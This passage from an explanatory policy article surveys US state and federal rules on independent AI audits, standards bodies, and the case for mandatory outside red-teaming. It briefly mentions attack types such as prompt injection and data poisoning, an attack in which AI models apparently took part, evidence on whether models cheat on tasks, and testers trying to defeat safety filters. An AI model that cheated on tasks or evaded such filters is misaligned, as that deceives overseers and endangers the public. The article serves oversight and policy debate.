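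The audit is still worth having. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reported compliance to proof that a company's processes "are actually operating as intended". An Illinois auditor would have to check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which Thezvi complained none of OpenAI's first embedded assessors would do.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the model or its training data, and an auditor who only has to check compliance may find it hard to argue that either is necessary.

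The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a developer whose products it also promotes, as Accenture promotes Anthropic's.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials are entitled only to the redacted copy. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them.

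Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the first fine could be at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue, and the EU's maximum would be roughly 15 times as large.

The Act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It does not cover forged payslips or unfair loan decisions.

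### California and New York

As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire third parties to verify their compliance, but legislators dropped this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Polk (2026) reported. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended law, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could lawfully report that no outside evaluators were involved, but customers would at least know this.

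New York's RAISE Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither state requires an independent audit.

California has instead started by setting standards for testers. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, a state agency must publish criteria by the start of 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess AI risks. A press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, says that the law establishes "independent, third-party evaluations" and also calls the framework voluntary. "Voluntary" is the more precise description, because the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's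 *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

An earlier, more ambitious draft would have had a new state commission write both minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law only requires the agency to consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and funding but don't have to publish what they find.

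Developers may still have a reason to use a verifier. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813, although the audit doesn't settle the case. A bank facing a claim from a rejected applicant might find such an audit useful.

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. Covered audits examine the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so a red team that only attacks a model probably won't have to register.

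Registered auditors can't audit their own work or have business ties that would be expected to impair their judgement. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the audited work at the company within the past 12 months. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened one safeguard while revising the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

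AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe the limits of their work, including anything in scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. A reader would then know whether the auditor had looked for a problem and found none or had been unable to look. However, the auditor only has to give the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

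### Voluntary promises in Washington

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord with President Trump. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An auditor could do this by reading procedures and interviewing staff, without attacking a model. The accord is voluntary, and NPR took it as a sign that no federal regulation was coming for now.

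An executive order that Trump signed in June also created a voluntary process for federal officials to vet the most advanced AI models for national-security risks, for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish its framework for these reviews, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government too. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what officials looked for in a vetted model.

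A congressional discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Illinois could let developers follow a future federal law instead of the state's rules, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

### What the standards add

Standards are voluntary, but several of these laws rely on them. Developers in Illinois and New York must describe how they incorporate national and international standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to list the standards they apply, and its examples include NIST and the International Organization for Standardization.

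NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing risks. It recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers, so a bank could follow it without hiring an outsider. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks, including data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and the extraction of training data, and discusses the limits of known defences. It gives testers common terms but doesn't set the number of attacks a model must withstand.

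MITRE ATLAS illustrates its catalogue of attacks with examples from real incidents and research. The bank's testers could use it to check for types of attack they had overlooked. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a guide to red teaming generative AI in January 2025. The guide covers the model, the software and infrastructure around it, and how the whole system behaves in use, so it is closer to a test plan than the other documents are. None of the three organisations certifies that a system has passed.

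Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Like the Illinois audit, the standard concerns procedures more than resistance to attack. The planned ISO/IEC specification for red teaming could eventually give auditors an agreed way to judge the attacks themselves.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

One argument for making independent testing mandatory is that developers can otherwise decide how long evaluators get. OpenAI gave SecureBio even less time than the two had agreed. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that changing this would require a legal mandate that also specifies how extensive the tests must be. California's policy working group, cited by MultiState, argued that companies' commercial interests won't match the public's unless companies are open about their work and outsiders assess the risks. A mandate would also stop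 a developer from gaining time on its competitors by skipping the tests.

Supporters of independent AI audits often compare them to financial audits. At a hearing on AB 1405 reported by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". The comparison is useful but makes AI auditing seem more mature than it is. Financial auditors can check a company against detailed accounting rules, and Arthur Andersen still approved Enron's accounts.

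Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made roughly this objection at the same hearing. She called the bill "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards and no agreed way to judge an auditor's quality. Some evaluators also criticize their methods. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and said of evaluating whole systems and groups of agents, "It's a mess." Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make sure that results are informative beyond the test settings.

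Mallen also thinks tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Developers rely on the same imperfect methods when they decide whether to release a model, so the faults of those methods are a reason to let outsiders see the results. The immaturity of testing methods is a strong objection to a law that would declare models safe once they had passed a test, but a much weaker objection to one that gives testers access and time and requires them to publish what they found and what they couldn't examine.

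A shortage of testers is a more practical difficulty. METR has six people at Anthropic, and the EU's Code of Practice has an exception for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. The work is also expensive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI supplied the credits free, for use on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. If a law created a sudden demand for testers, inexperienced firms might meet it, and their reports could give customers false confidence.

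Mandates for frontier developers would cover only a few companies, and Illinois has allowed until 2028 to prepare. A guaranteed market should also attract more testers. Illinois and New York already divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers, and they could use similar fees to pay testers chosen by the state. Experienced testers would still not become available quickly, so a sensible mandate would begin with the few most dangerous capabilities and expand as the profession grew.

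The complaint that compliance becomes a checklist is the hardest to answer. Under the Illinois law, an auditor can confirm that a risk assessment exists, that a senior manager signed it and that the company published it on time, without learning whether the safeguards work. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect. This could expose real faults or simply teach a company which documents to have ready. More detailed rules may make the problem worse, which was American banks' complaint about the model-risk guidance that SR 26-2 replaced.

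The best reply is to require some attacks as part of the audit. Supervised tests of banks already include attacks, and the testers have to show how far they got. A state could let the auditor pick a few safeguards from the developer's framework and have independent testers try to defeat them on the released model. If the framework described a filter against requests for help with biological weapons, testers would have to try to get past it, and confirming that the filter was documented and switched on would no longer be enough.
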